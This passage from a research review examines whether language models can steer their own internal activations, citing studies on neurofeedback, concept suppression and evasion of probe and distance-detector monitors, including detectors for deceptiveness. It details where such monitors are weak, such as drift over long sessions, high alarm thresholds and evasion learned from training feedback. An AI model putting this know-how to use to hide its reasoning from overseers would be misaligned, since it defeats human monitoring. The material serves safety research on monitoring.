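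Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, separated the two explanations more directly. A model wrote a sentence each turn, saw a score computed from its own activations, and tried to push the score up or down. In other sessions, a different model wrote the sentences while the score still came from the first model's activations. A range of 100 points covered the scores of the middle 98% of ordinary sentences. By the twentieth turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own score by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. But both models moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so they had probably learned which sentences score well.

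The researchers then fixed the sentence and tested ten models on 42 scores. Seven models showed no control. For the other three, the gap between the score when trying to raise it and the score when trying to lower it was 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4 points. If scores on ordinary sentences follow a bell curve, 1.8 points is about 0.08 standard deviations.

The models did no better against safety monitors. Baldelli and colleagues trained probes for six properties, including deceptiveness, and had eight models repeat sentences that the probes flagged. No model learned to lower the scores, and only Qwen3.5-27B could raise them, by about a point. Letting the models reason first did not help. The probes' scores for the same sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random, so a long conversation changed the scores far more than the models did on purpose. A distance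 detector fitted to short conversations could well drift in the same way, but the experiment did not include one.

### Naming the concept makes control easier

Models do much better when the instruction names the concept. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) repeated Lindsey's copying task on 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They measured how far each instruction moved activations along the concept's direction, in units of the normal variation between sentences.

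| Instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| Think about the concept | Rises by 5 to 16 standard deviations in most models |
| Do not think about it | Falls below the level with no instruction by at most 1.45, and usually by less than 0.5 |
| Think about it at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 | Most models put the levels largely in the right order |
| Think about it only at one named layer | No model could |

Llama 3.1 8B had the highest overall control score, and within most families the newer models scored lower than the older ones, so control did not simply grow with capability. Kowalski and colleagues caution that control in newer models may take forms their benchmark does not measure.

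In their monitoring tests, probes and three other tools for reading activations usually detected a concept that a model had been told to think about, and mostly missed one it had been told to suppress. The misses are weak evidence that a model can hide a concept it is using. A model told to suppress bread while copying a sentence about a bus doesn't need to think about bread, so if its representation of bread stays at the usual level, there may be no thought for a monitor to detect. A model that deceives a user presumably has to represent something about the deception to carry it out, and none of these experiments tested whether a model can suppress a concept while using it. The instruction to suppress the concept was also in the transcript, so any monitor that reads the transcript would catch it.

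A distance detector could easily miss a single concept, even when the model is not trying to hide it. In the 4,096-dimensional example, a typical activation has to move nearly 15 standard deviations along one direction to set off the alarm. In the table, most models' activations moved less than that, even when the models were told to think about the concept. The units are not quite comparable, because Kowalski and colleagues averaged over each sentence and used only 50 neutral sentences as their baseline.

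### What deliberate evasion says about ordinary models

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey et al., 2024) reports tests in which both chosen inputs and models trained for the purpose could keep activations within a distance detector's normal range. The tests show that a model can misbehave while its activations look ordinary, but they don't measure how often this happens when nobody is trying to cause it. The opponents in the tests searched for such activations, whereas ordinary training doesn't select for them unless the monitor's score feeds back into training, in which case evasion can arise as a by-product.

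The evidence so far is fairly reassuring for models that have not been trained to evade monitors. In *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) found that prompting alone left their probes' detection rates mostly unchanged in such models. The activations shifted slightly in the direction that lowers the score, which fits the small effects Baldelli and colleagues measured. Keenan and colleagues also found that a check for unusual activations still constrained a model they had trained to evade probes, although they doubt it would be enough against a model that had acquired the skill naturally.

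A distance detector's score is also harder for a model to control than a named concept. To lower the score on purpose, a model would need some sense of what counts as normal across thousands of directions at the monitored layer. The control experiments mostly scored single directions, and none measured whether models can do this. A model that cannot target a named layer seems unlikely to manage it.

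One reason not to rely too heavily on this is that Baldelli and colleagues tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, and they say more capable models might behave differently. Another is that control seems to develop without anyone training for it. Kowalski and colleagues followed two Olmo models through training, and their overall control scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early on to about 0.4 by the end. They recommend measuring control again in every new generation of models, and not training models against the benchmark, since that might only hide the ability.
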